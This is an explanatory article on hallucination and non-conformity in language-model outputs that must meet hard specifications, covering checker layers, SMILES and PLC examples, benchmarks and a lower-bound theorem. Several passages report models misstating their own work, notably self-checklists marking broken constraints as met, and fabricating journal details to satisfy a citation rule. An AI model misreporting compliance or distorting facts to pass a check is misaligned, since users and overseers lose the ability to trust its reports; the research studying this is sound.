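# Hallucination in language-model outputs that must obey hard specifications

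## What does it mean for a model's output to be bound by a hard specification?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Engineers and scientists use such models to write text for machines, such as circuit descriptions in Verilog, cloud configurations in Terraform, scripts for CAD software, and molecules in chemical notation. Verilog and Terraform are domain-specific languages (DSLs), formal languages that each serve one field. Another program reads the output, and output that is nearly right often fails outright. For example, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) note in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that a single missing brace in JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, can stop the next step from running.

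A hard specification is a set of requirements that an output must meet in full. An output that breaks any of them is non-conforming and unusable, however good the rest is. Some non-conforming outputs contain hallucinations, while others contain only ordinary errors, such as a loop that runs once too often. Definitions of hallucination vary, but here it means content that relies on something that does not exist or cannot be true.

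### Text from a probability distribution

Models read and write tokens, short runs of characters from a fixed vocabulary. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, define a language model as a function that takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling procedure draws one token, appends it to the text and calls the function again. It stops when it draws a special end token or runs out of budget. If $x$ is the request and $y = y_1, \dots, y_T$ is the output, the probability of the whole output is a product of these steps:

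$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

No factor in this product refers to a rule. The training text contains a lot of code with closed brackets, so the model usually gives a closing bracket a high probability where one is due. The model has learned this pattern, but nothing enforces it. If the closing bracket gets a probability of 0.98, about one run in fifty continues with something else, and the procedure carries on as before.

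A setting called temperature controls how often the procedure picks less likely tokens. At zero, it always picks the most probable token. This removes chance but adds no check, since the most probable token can be wrong.

Diffusion language models, which are a minority, start from noise and refine the whole text at once instead of working from left to right, but this process does not enforce rules either. In *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax*, Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026) write that exact formats are difficult to impose on such models. With a guidance method they built for this, outputs satisfied the required pattern 68% to 96% of the time.

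### Hard constraints, soft constraints and checkers

*Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?* (Gârbacea and Mei, 2022) defines a constraint as a testable statement about the output and a condition as a testable statement about the input. A constraint is hard if the test returns only yes or no, and soft if it returns a degree of similarity, as with a request to stay close to a topic.

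Writers of internet standards use capitalized words to make a related distinction. In Bradner's *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (1997), MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD lets an engineer depart from the rule for a valid reason after weighing the consequences. So "soft" can mean that a requirement comes in degrees or that it has exceptions, and "hard" excludes both.

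One request often carries both kinds of constraint. Previti, Vandikas and colleagues (2026) put the hard requirements in a formal specification and leave the user's goals and preferences in the prompt in *Specification-Guided Generation for Large Language Models*. In their running example, a laptop order, the specification defines which combinations of parts are allowed, and the words "gaming laptop" in the prompt guide the model's choice among them.

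The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *security specification* as a document that states requirements in a "complete, precise, verifiable manner", often with the procedures for checking them. A one-line English request to a model is rarely complete, precise or verifiable. Previti and colleagues use the narrower term "formal specification" for a mathematically precise description of the properties every admissible output must have.

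A checker is a program that tests an output against part of a specification and accepts or rejects it. Parsers, compilers, simulators and proof assistants (programs that verify each step of a mathematical proof) are checkers. An output that passes a checker can still violate the rest of the specification, as when a compiler accepts a program that computes the wrong thing.

Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, supplies a compact notation. Number the requirements $k = 1, \dots, K$ and let

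$$H_k(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if output } y \text{ breaks requirement } k \text{ for request } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The output conforms only if every $H_k(x,y)$ is 0. Mohandas also defines a weighted sum of the violations, so that some faults count for more than others. Under a hard specification, the weights don't affect whether the output conforms, because a single violation is enough to make it fail.

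Under this all-or-nothing rule, a model that meets each of 100 independent requirements 99% of the time produces a conforming output in only about 37% of runs, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Requirements in real outputs are rarely independent, so the figure is only an illustration of how a model can get nearly every detail right and still produce mostly unusable files.

### Five layers of a specification

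The requirements on an output fall into five layers, and they differ mainly in what it takes to test them.

| Layer | What must hold | What can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | The text is well formed in the target language | Parser, schema checker |
| Vocabulary | Everything the text names exists: an element, a library function, a type of cloud resource | Lookup in a list, registry or symbol table |
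| Relations | The values fit together | Type checker, constraint solver, valence check |
| Behaviour or task | The output does what the request asked | Tests, simulation, proof, comparison with a reference |
| Intent | The request asked for what the user needs | Usually nobody but the user |

The laptop order shows why relations between values need a separate layer. Previti and colleagues give a configuration with an i7 processor, 8 GB of memory, a dedicated graphics card and a standard battery. Each value is permitted, so a schema checker accepts the order. But an i7 also requires at least 16 GB of memory, and a dedicated graphics card requires an extended battery, so the order breaks both rules.

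Checkers for grammar, vocabulary and relations can usually work from the output $y$ and the rules of the language, so everyone who uses the language can run the same checker. Checking whether the output does the task also requires the request $x$, so each new request needs its own test, reference answer or formal property. This is the main reason good checkers are plentiful for the lower layers and scarce for the higher ones.

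Tools combine the layers differently. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 18 domain-specific languages, pairs a syntax check with a task check for each language. For Verilog, a compiler checks the syntax, and a simulation checks the task by running the circuit against a testbench, a program that feeds it inputs and inspects its outputs. For Terraform, the tool's own validation and planning commands run first, followed by policy checks written for the particular task. In Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, the proof assistant performs both checks, provided the proof contains no placeholder for a missing step.

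Zhou and colleagues class the task check as fully executable for only 11 of the 18 languages. For some of the others, the check inspects structure instead. For example, a chart specification passes if its parts match the intended chart. A pass at the task layer is therefore stronger evidence in some fields than in others.

Even when the output can be run, the kind of check matters. Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that tests cover finitely many inputs, so a program can pass them all and still fail on another input. A proof covers every possible input, but it needs a much richer specification.

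### One request through the layers

A user might ask a model to write toluene in SMILES, a notation that puts a molecule on a single line of text. Toluene is a solvent whose molecule is a ring of six carbon atoms with a seventh carbon attached. In SMILES, letters stand for atoms, neighbouring letters share a bond, parentheses enclose a branch, and two matching digits join a pair of atoms to close a ring. Lower-case letters mark atoms in an aromatic ring, the kind found in benzene, and most hydrogen atoms are left out.

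The output `C1CC` fails on grammar. The digit 1 opens a ring and no second 1 closes it.

However, whoever writes a parser partly decides which rules belong to the grammar. The production rules in Depth-First's *SMILES Formal Grammar Revisited* (2020) allow a ring number after an atom without requiring a matching one, so those rules alone would admit `C1CC`. *GramSeq-DTA* (2024), a paper on predicting how drugs bind to their targets, explains that the assignment of ring digits is not context-free, meaning that the usual kind of formal grammar cannot describe it. Documentation for the chemistry toolkit Open Babel, *SMILES format using Smiley parser (smy)*, lists an unmatched ring digit as a semantics error and an unmatched parenthesis as a syntax error. The error tables in *Chemical Language Models for Natural Products* (2026) put both under syntax. Two studies could therefore report different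 syntax error rates for the same strings.

The output `[Xq]` has the right form for an atom in square brackets, but it fails on vocabulary because no element has that symbol. A parser won't necessarily catch this error. According to its Debian manual page, the *Chemistry::OpenSMILES* parser accepts any one- or two-letter symbol between brackets, even if no such element exists.

The SMILES string `C(C)(C)(C)(C)C` fails on relations. Its parentheses balance and carbon is a real element, but the first carbon is bonded to five others, and carbon normally forms four bonds. *GramSeq-DTA* notes that a SMILES grammar can generate this sort of molecule. Catching the error takes a program that builds the molecule and counts the bonds, such as RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit. RDKit's documentation shows a similar error, an oxygen atom with three bonds. RDKit returns no molecule, only a message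 that the atom's valence, the number of bonds it forms, is greater than permitted.

`c1ccccc1` passes all of these tests but is still wrong, because it represents benzene and the user asked for a different molecule. A checker cannot detect this error without knowing the request.

The outputs `Cc1ccccc1` and `c1ccccc1C` are both correct. They list the same atoms in a different order, so a checker that compared strings letter by letter would wrongly reject one. RDKit avoids this by converting every spelling of a molecule into a single canonical string. Its documentation shows three spellings of pyridine converted to the same string. Zhou and colleagues use this kind of canonical equivalence as their task check for SMILES.

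A fault at one layer can also keep a checker from reporting faults at later ones. A string that does not parse yields no molecule, so the checker cannot count its bonds or compare it with toluene. *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* (2025) sorts invalid strings from language models into six classes according to RDKit's messages, and records only the first error when a string has several. Such counts understate the faults that would be found later in the check.

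They also vary widely from one language to another. In the tables of *Chemical Language Models for Natural Products*, unclosed rings make up roughly 43% to 51% of the errors and valence faults about 4% to 10%. Computer code can show the opposite pattern. Biagiola and colleagues cite earlier work on TypeScript, a programming language, in which only about 6% of the compilation errors in model-written programs were purely syntactic and about 94% broke the language's type rules, which govern what kinds of value can go where.

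### Intent

A correct string for toluene may still not meet the user's need. The user may have typed the wrong solvent's name or misunderstood what toluene dissolves. In the notation above, $H_k(x,y)$ depends on the request and the output, and neither contains that need. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) similarly concludes that software cannot be formally guaranteed correct while the intention exists only in the user's mind and in an imperfect description of it.

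Ambiguous requests produce this failure even when nobody makes a mistake. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Both programs run, and only the user can tell which is right, so Lahiri concludes that the user is the only oracle for whether a specification is correct.

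Writing the intent down formally turns part of it into a task requirement that a checker can test. But the formal version can also be wrong. Lahiri describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

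TiCoder, a system Lahiri discusses, is one partial substitute for an intent checker. It generates several candidate programs and searches for inputs on which they disagree, and the user then picks the correct result. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. A person still has to do the judging, and the answers cover only the cases the system presents.

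### Four families of remedy

Most of the work on conformity concerns the layers below intent, and the remedies fall into four groups. During generation, constrained decoding blocks tokens that would make a conforming output impossible. Retrieval finds relevant documents, such as a library's manual, and adds them to the prompt. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples or rewards from one field. Checking and repair runs a checker on the output and, if it fails, sends the error messages back to the model for another attempt.

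## How do these errors differ from getting a fact wrong, and why do they arise?

Surveys of hallucination usually divide it into errors of factuality and errors of faithfulness. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives an example of each. A model that names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia makes a factuality error, because the answer is false. If a model is asked to translate a sentence into Arabic and replies with a different English sentence, it makes a faithfulness error, because the answer departs from the input.

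Errors against a specification don't fit this division well. In the toluene example, `[Xq]` resembles a factuality error, since no such element exists, and the string for benzene is unfaithful to the request. But `C1CC`, with its unclosed ring, makes no claim about the world, and it doesn't contradict the prompt, since the user never mentioned ring digits. It breaks a rule in the definition of SMILES, which is a separate document.

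Some taxonomies extend faithfulness to cover such cases. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts a response as a faithfulness hallucination if it fails even one explicit or implicit requirement of the query. *HAD* (2025) also puts unmet format and length requirements under faithfulness, but attributes them to a failure to follow instructions rather than to contradictory content. *HalluScan* (2026) puts them in a third category, "instruction hallucination". The broadest of these definitions groups a loop that runs once too often with a call to a function that doesn't exist, although the two need different repairs. A programmer can correct the loop itself but has to find a replacement, if one exists, for the missing function.

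### A written standard that programs can partly check

*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that factual errors are hard to study partly because no single authoritative source exists to check them against. Researchers also disagree on whether an unverifiable statement counts as a hallucination. By contrast, a programming language has a reference manual and a compiler, and a software library has a finite list of functions.

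*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) grades models without human judgement by checking their answers against lists of the public functions in 29 releases of three Python libraries (PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy). A lookup classifies each answer as correct, a real function but the wrong one, a function from a different release, or a name that appears in none of the tracked releases.

The written standard can have gaps. Cipollone and colleagues compared each library's documentation with the installed software and left 3.4% of their entries undecided because the two conflicted. PyTorch's `torch.Size` had been public since the earliest releases but did not appear in the official documentation until July 2024.

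Programs that check a model's output can have bugs too. For *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) wrote a program to test whether generated code obeyed stated engineering rules. Of 67 flagged failures that were reviewed, 20 were false alarms, some caused by keywords inside comments. But Tang could correct the program and run it again on the same code, which is rarely possible with a disputed claim in prose.

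### One fault can void the output

A biography with one wrong date is still mostly useful, whereas a hard specification allows no faults at all. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a general formula for this case. If an output needs $N$ independent choices and each fails with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that all of them are right is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le e^{-\varepsilon N}.$$

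If an output involves 1,000 choices and each is right 99.9% of the time, only about 37% of outputs are entirely right ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$). The earlier example of 100 requirements gave almost the same figure because the expected number of faults, $\varepsilon N$, is 1 in both cases. For 99% of the 1,000-choice outputs to be entirely right, each choice would have to be right about 99.999% of the time.

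Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because each token depends on the ones before it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes how one error corrupts the text that the model conditions on for everything that follows, so faults tend to cluster. Under a hard specification, the later faults in a cluster make no difference, because the first has already made the output invalid. For a given average number of faults, clustering therefore increases the share of valid outputs. If the 1,000-choice outputs still averaged one fault each, but the faults came in bunches of ten, about 90% of outputs would contain none.

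Research suggests that accuracy could fall faster or slower than the formula implies. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on long repetitive tasks with a single right answer. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for short sequences, then dropped to zero around a certain length, faster than independent errors would predict. Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that accuracy should fall more slowly than the formula implies. They cite measurements in which only 5% to 10% of tokens really depended on distant context, while the rest became easier to predict as the text grew. The true share for a given task could therefore be higher or lower than the 37% reference point.

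### Truths that change with the software version

A library's functions change with its releases, whereas a fact such as a country's capital rarely changes. Cipollone and colleagues found that 33% to 71% of the functions they tracked, depending on the library, were added, removed or given different parameters during the period covered. Even the strongest models scored 7 to 10 points lower on these functions than on stable ones. Stating the required version in the prompt made no measurable difference, but supplying the right documentation helped. Most wrong answers named a real function from the same library rather than an invented one.

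The models in this test had no tools and no reasoning budget, so a coding agent that can read the installed library might do better. Cipollone and colleagues reply that an agent looks something up only when it recognizes a gap in its knowledge. An outdated call that still runs does not alert it to one.

The same program can be right under one release of a library and wrong under another. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) runs generated code under an old and a new release, and keeps only the tasks where the result differs. A program can also run but use deprecated functions, which the maintainers advise against. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) therefore reports a strict score that rejects deprecated functions and a lenient one that accepts them. The best of its customized models scored 26.83% on the strict measure and about 5 points higher on the lenient one.

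### When conformity and truth pull apart

An output can be true but violate its specification, or meet it but be false. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) shows how pressure to meet the specification can turn the first kind of error into the second.

Niimi asked two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. Computer scientists publish much of their best-known work at conferences, so the journal rule was deliberately hard to meet. The prompt required every field of the record, including volume and page numbers, and allowed no explanation, so the models had no way to answer "I don't know". They had no search tools. Niimi tested each model with reasoning turned up, which makes it write out intermediate steps before answering, and with reasoning turned off or to the minimum. Twenty students looked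 up the resulting records on Google Scholar, and Niimi checked their work.

Each row in the table below covers 250 records. The last column shows the records left after subtracting those with any of the three kinds of fault, though these may still contain small errors such as a wrong page number.

| Model and setting | Real paper, not from a journal | Real paper, altered to look like a journal article | Invented paper | None of these |
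|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 74.8% | 4.8% | 8.0% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 13.2% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 66.0% | 6.8% | 6.0% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | 26.0% | 12.8% | 12.0% | 49.2% |

Without reasoning, the models mostly broke the rule by citing real conference papers and preprints. With reasoning, they broke it far less often, but they altered the details of real papers about twice as often. For example, one model cited the Autoformer paper, which appeared at the conference NeurIPS, as an IEEE journal article and made up a volume, an issue and page numbers. The models also invented papers more often with reasoning, though the increase was statistically significant only for Gemini.

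Niimi describes this as a shift from honest violations to distortions that are harder to detect. That description fits the added errors, but the last column shows that reasoning also produced many more acceptable records. The test covers one field and two model families, and the models had no permitted way to decline, so the rates may not carry over to other tasks.

A checker that requires a journal name would reject an accurate conference citation and accept the altered Autoformer record. Searching for the title would not expose the alteration either, because the paper exists. When a rule is easier to satisfy with false information than with true information, the conformity rate can rise along with the number of false records.

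### A lower bound on errors

Some errors follow from the way models learn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the error rate of a base model, which is a model fitted to a large body of text but not yet trained further. The proof compares the task of producing valid outputs with the task of telling valid outputs from invalid ones.

A finite set of plausible outputs splits into valid outputs $V$ and errors $E$. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that contains no errors, and the model has learned a distribution $\hat p$. The model's error rate, $\text{err}$, is the probability that $\hat p$ assigns to $E$.

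Now set a quiz in which half the items come from $p$ and half are errors drawn uniformly from $E$. Use the model as a classifier that labels an output valid if its probability under $\hat p$ is above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of quiz items it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"), then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probabilities that $\hat p$ and $p$ assign to outputs above the threshold.

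The proof starts by writing twice the quiz error as the share of errors accepted plus the share of valid items rejected. Every accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$ under the model, so the model generates accepted errors at least as often as the quiz draws them from $E$. The rejected valid items lie at or below this threshold, where $p$ puts at most $\delta$ more probability than $\hat p$ does. The probability that $\hat p$ puts there falls either on errors, which count towards $\text{err}$, or on valid outputs. There are at most $|V|$ such valid outputs, each with probability at most $1/|E|$, so together they account for at most $|V|/|E|$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

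The bound implies a high error rate when the last two terms are small and the quiz is hard. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is usually small after standard training, because otherwise simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its fit. Birthdays satisfy the other conditions because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and no pattern helps with a date missing from the training text. A related theorem about such arbitrary facts puts the error rate at or above roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), contrasts such one-off details with grammar, which recurs throughout the text and does not force errors in this way.

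Much of this applies to specifications, because the set $E$ can be any set of errors, including outputs that break a rule, and the general form of the theorem covers prompts. The theorem suggests that models should learn a common language's grammar well and make more mistakes with rarely mentioned names. The TypeScript figures cited earlier are consistent with this, since about 6% of compilation errors were purely syntactic, but type errors include much more than wrong names.

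The bound weakens when a request has many correct answers. With prompts, the ratio $|V|/|E|$ becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of plausible errors for any prompt. If one request has a thousand acceptable programs and another has only a thousand plausible wrong ones, the ratio is 1 and the bound gives no information. Kalai and colleagues also assume that the prompt and the response determine whether an answer is valid. A request that omits the library version violates this assumption.

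The bound also doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished system. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers from a fixed database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". Constrained decoding and checking also change what reaches the user, so the system's output no longer follows $\hat p$.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but common scoring methods discourage this. Kalai and colleagues show that if a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, declining to answer is never the best choice. Software tests usually score this way. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, a patch that fails its tests earns nothing, and neither does "I don't know". Developers who select models by such scores favour those that guess a function's name over those that say they don't know it.

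### Scarce and mixed training data

A function from last month's release may appear in the training text once or never, and a DSL with little public code has many functions that are just as rare. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy fell for recent library releases with little training coverage. Cipollone and colleagues found the same pattern, with the largest gaps on functions from the newest releases.

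Scarcity of training code may not be the whole cause. In the LibEvoBench tests, how close a release was to a model's training cutoff did not explain the decline in scores. Scores for three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model declined almost in parallel, although the larger ones scored higher overall. Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to training text that mixes code for many versions without separating them. If they are right, adding more such code could reinforce an outdated answer.

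### Habits that compete with stated rules

A model can also break a rule written in its prompt. Tang gave models 12 programming tasks, each with six constraints. Two of the six were "counter-intuitive", meaning they ruled out the approach a model would probably take by default. Across 247 complete runs, the models met 99.8% of the ordinary constraints and 90.5% of the counter-intuitive ones.

Rewording the constraints did not help. Average compliance stayed between 96.3% and 97.2% whether Tang wrote them as compact tags, short phrases or full sentences.

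The gap comes from a few rules that models broke almost every time. Tang attributes 36 of the 47 failures to default habits, and all 36 occurred in two web-page tasks with rules about CSS, the language that sets a page's appearance. In one task, 19 of 21 runs used inline styles, which the prompt banned. The other task required CSS Modules, a method that keeps styles in a separate file, but also asked for a single-file output. Tang acknowledges that these requirements conflict, so habit may not explain every failure there.

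In a follow-up with one model, Tang tested eight bans unrelated to CSS. The model obeyed seven of them in every run and broke the eighth, a ban on Python's `urllib` package, in all nine. It avoided `urllib` for the network connection, as instructed, but used `urllib.parse` to split up the web address. A 9-point average is therefore a poor guide to any particular rule. Whether the model obeys a ban seems to depend on how strongly the training text ties the banned tool to the task.

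### Constraints a model can repeat and still break

Longer conversations add another kind of failure. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), Kruthof gave seven models 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints such as a budget or a minimum sample size. In the main condition, the user pushed for changes over several turns, with requests such as "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof used a separate query to ask the model to restate the brief, and kept the reply out of the main conversation.

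The restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, yet many final proposals broke or stretched a constraint that the model had just repeated correctly. Kruthof calls the share of such runs the "knows-but-violates" rate. It ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and from 42.1% to 98.7% with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The brief remained in the model's context throughout, so forgetting cannot explain the result.

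The exact rates deserve little weight because they depend heavily on the judge. Most of the cases Opus counted also stretched a constraint rather than violating it outright. The finding that pressure increases violations is better supported. Human raters found a violation in 7.7% of the proposals written in a single turn and in 36.6% of those written under pressure.

It is less clear that the same thing happens with code. In a small coding pilot, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed to comply fully in 19 of 20 single-turn runs, so pressure could hardly make it worse. The samples for the other two models were too small to show whether pressure had an effect.

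Asking the models to check their own work did not expose the problem. Kruthof asked them to end with a checklist of the constraints. In the research proposals from the five commercial models, these checklists included 229 constraints that the judge had marked as stretched or broken. The models marked 223 of them as met and none as broken.

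## How often do outputs fail in engineering and science, and at which layer?

The models in Kruthof's tests reported almost every broken constraint as met, so failure rates have to be measured with checkers outside the model. Studies of engineering output usually check first whether the field's own tools accept the file (roughly, structural validity) and then whether the file does what the user requested (semantic correctness).

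### Eighteen languages under one protocol

Zhou and colleagues made the widest comparison with DSL-Bench. They grouped 13,045 research papers into 18 application domains and chose one language for each domain. The languages include Verilog, Terraform, Lean, GDScript (for video games) and Nextflow (for bioinformatics workflows). Seven models attempted the tasks at temperature zero, without worked examples in the prompt. Averaged over the 126 pairs of language and model, 31.37% of outputs passed the syntax check and 11.64% passed the task check, so about 63% of the outputs that passed the syntax check failed the task check. If every task counts equally instead of every pair, the pass rates are 33.13% and 8.10%.

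"Syntax" here covers more than grammar. A query in Cypher, a language for graph databases, passes the syntax check only if the database can run it. A SMILES string must pass RDKit, which also rejects impossible valences. The 31.37% therefore also depends on vocabulary and relations, and the share of outputs with sound grammar is probably higher.

The averages combine languages with very different results. Models did best on GDScript (47.14% of outputs passed the task check) and Verilog (42.40%). No model solved any task in Nextflow, OpenQASM 3 (used to describe quantum circuits) or UFL (used to write the equations behind physical simulations). Some of these figures are based on few tasks. GDScript had 30 and UFL had 25, so one task changes a model's score by three or four percentage points.

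To separate the effect of the language from that of the model, Zhou and colleagues fitted a simple additive formula. If $y_{d,m}$ is the pass rate of model $m$ on language $d$, then

$$y_{d,m} = \mu + \alpha_d + \beta_m + \epsilon_{d,m},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_d$ is the effect of the language, $\beta_m$ is the effect of the model, and $\epsilon_{d,m}$ is whatever remains. For the task check, the language accounted for 77% of the variation and the model for 8%. For the syntax check, the shares were 65% and 16%. The result barely changed when they kept only the 11 languages whose task check is fully executable.

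The choice of model still matters, despite its 8% share. On Verilog, DeepSeek-v3.2 passed 68% of tasks and the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, passed 16%. The model's share is low partly because every model scored at or near zero on several languages, leaving little room for differences. The share also depends on which models were tested. Five of the seven have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and Zhou and colleagues tested no closed frontier model, citing cost and the difficulty of reproducing results when a provider changes its service. Including stronger models would probably have raised the pass rates, and perhaps the model's share.

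Outputs in languages with equally poor scores can fail at different layers. Outputs in OpenQASM 3 and UFL mostly failed the first check. Nextflow outputs and behaviour trees often passed the first check but failed the second. Behaviour trees are XML files that tell a robot which actions to try and in what order. XML is a common format, and the robotics software accepted many of the files, but only 0.73% contained the right tree. The others had steps in the wrong order, lacked a necessary step, or passed data between steps incorrectly.

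Familiar syntax can also mislead models. Verilog-A shares Verilog's keywords and module layout but describes analog circuits, whose voltages and currents vary continuously, and models did much worse on it. When writing SysML v2, a language for modelling whole systems, they often included fragments of SysML v1. Version 1 is better represented in public text, so this looks like the mixing of library releases that Cipollone and colleagues found in Python code.

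Zhou and colleagues tested four properties of the languages as predictors of these scores. The best predictor was "knowledge demand", which measures how much specialist terminology and how many local function names a language uses. Its correlation with the task pass rate was −0.51. With only 18 languages, the 95% interval runs from −0.77 to almost zero, and the correlation is not statistically significant after a strict correction for testing four properties. Resemblance to common programming languages predicted very little.

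### Industrial controllers, scan by scan

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that runs machinery. It works in repeated scans, each time reading inputs such as buttons and sensors, running its program once, and updating outputs such as motors and valves. Some variables keep their values between scans, so the correct output can depend on earlier inputs as well as current ones. Engineers usually write the programs in Structured Text, a language from the international standard IEC 61131-3.

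*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CycleBench, a benchmark built from 301 existing controller programs. The model receives a written requirement and a list of inputs and outputs, but not the original program. A test harness then runs the generated program and the original with the same inputs and simulated clock, compares every output after every scan, and fails the task if any output differs.

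One failure shows why they compare every scan. The task was a shift register, a row of four bits called Q0 to Q3. On each clock signal, every bit should move one place along, and a new bit, D0, should enter at Q0. Separate "set" and "reset" inputs turn all four bits on or off.

The original program copies Q2 into Q3, then Q1 into Q2, then Q0 into Q1, and finally D0 into Q0, so it reads each old value before overwriting it. GPT-4o wrote the same assignments in the opposite order. Its program first copies D0 into Q0 and then copies Q0, which now holds the new value, into Q1. By the end of the scan, all four bits hold D0.

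| Scan | Event | Correct output (Q0–Q3) | GPT-4o's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Set | 1111 | 1111 |
| 12 | Shift, with D0 = 0 | 0111 | 0000 |
| 13 | Hold | 0111 | 0000 |
| 14 | Reset | 0000 | 0000 |

The program compiles and finishes with the right outputs. It is wrong only in scans 12 and 13, and the reset then removes the evidence. Nothing in it is invented, so this is an ordinary error rather than a hallucination.

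Chen and colleagues collected 9,632 results from eight models using four prompting methods: a direct request and adapted versions of three published systems. The program compiled in 83.99% of cases and also behaved correctly in 72.07%, a gap of 11.92 percentage points. The table gives the results for direct requests.

| Model | Compiled | Behaved correctly | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.68% | 84.39% | 12.29 |
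| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.70% | 82.72% | 7.97 |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.04% | 79.73% | 9.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.04% | 78.07% | 10.96 |
| GPT-4o | 84.39% | 72.76% | 11.63 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.40% | 71.10% | 9.30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.07% | 69.77% | 10.30 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.10% | 58.47% | 10.63 |

Methods whose programs compile more often don't necessarily produce more correct programs. LLM4PLC, one of the adapted systems, plans the program first and sends compiler errors back to the model. It had the highest compile rate of the four methods, 90.53% against 84.93% for direct requests. But 74.42% of its programs were correct, almost the same as for direct requests (74.63%).

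The gap also grows with the length of the original program, from under 4 points for programs of at most 20 lines to 24 points for those of more than 80. In the longest group, fewer than half of the generated programs behaved correctly.

For five of the models, Chen and colleagues sorted the failures of direct requests by type. Of 1,505 attempts, 9.70% failed to compile and 10.43% compiled but misbehaved. Judging by the compiler's first message, malformed statements and declarations caused just over half of the compilation failures, and invalid references to variables caused 14%. Most of the 157 programs that misbehaved updated an output wrongly, made a mistake in arithmetic or at a boundary, or did things in the wrong order. One program ran a timer before giving it the current reading from a motion sensor, so a light came on one scan late. A second annotator independently labelled 40 of these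 failures and agreed on 33.

Comparing the outputs at fewer points, with the same programs and inputs, missed some of the 157 failures. Checking every fifth scan, along with the first and last of each run, missed 34, though the number ranged from 19 to 44 depending on where the count started. Checking every second scan missed 11, and checking only the final scan missed 98. In 144 of the 157 cases, the outputs differed for a while and then agreed again, as they did in the shift register.

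Even the full comparison is limited because the typical task has one test scenario of 15 scans. All runs also use simulated time, so they don't show whether a physical controller would respond quickly enough.

### Formal specifications, designs, mechanical parts and cloud code

TLA+ is a language for describing how distributed systems may behave, and Amazon has used it since 2011 to verify services such as S3 storage. A parser checks the syntax of a TLA+ specification, and a model checker then explores every state that a small version of the system can reach. Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, tested 30 models on 26 specifications. Their headline pass rates, 26.6% for the parser and 8.6% for the model checker, come from different prompting strategies. The strategy that passed the parser most often had no model-checker passes among the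 25 open-weight models. The strategy that reached 8.6% on the model checker, which guides the model through the parts of a specification, had a parser rate of 24.9%. Bisharat and colleagues trace at least 97% of the model-checking failures under the strategies with no passes to the test environment, for example to modules that the checker couldn't find, so those zeros are weak evidence of what the models can do.

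They describe five recurring faults, all of which they call hallucinations:

- mathematical symbols such as ∈ where TLA+ requires plain keyboard characters
- syntax from other languages, above all semicolons, which appeared in 12.6% of files under the guided strategy
- the model's private reasoning, left in the output
- text far longer or shorter than the specification needed
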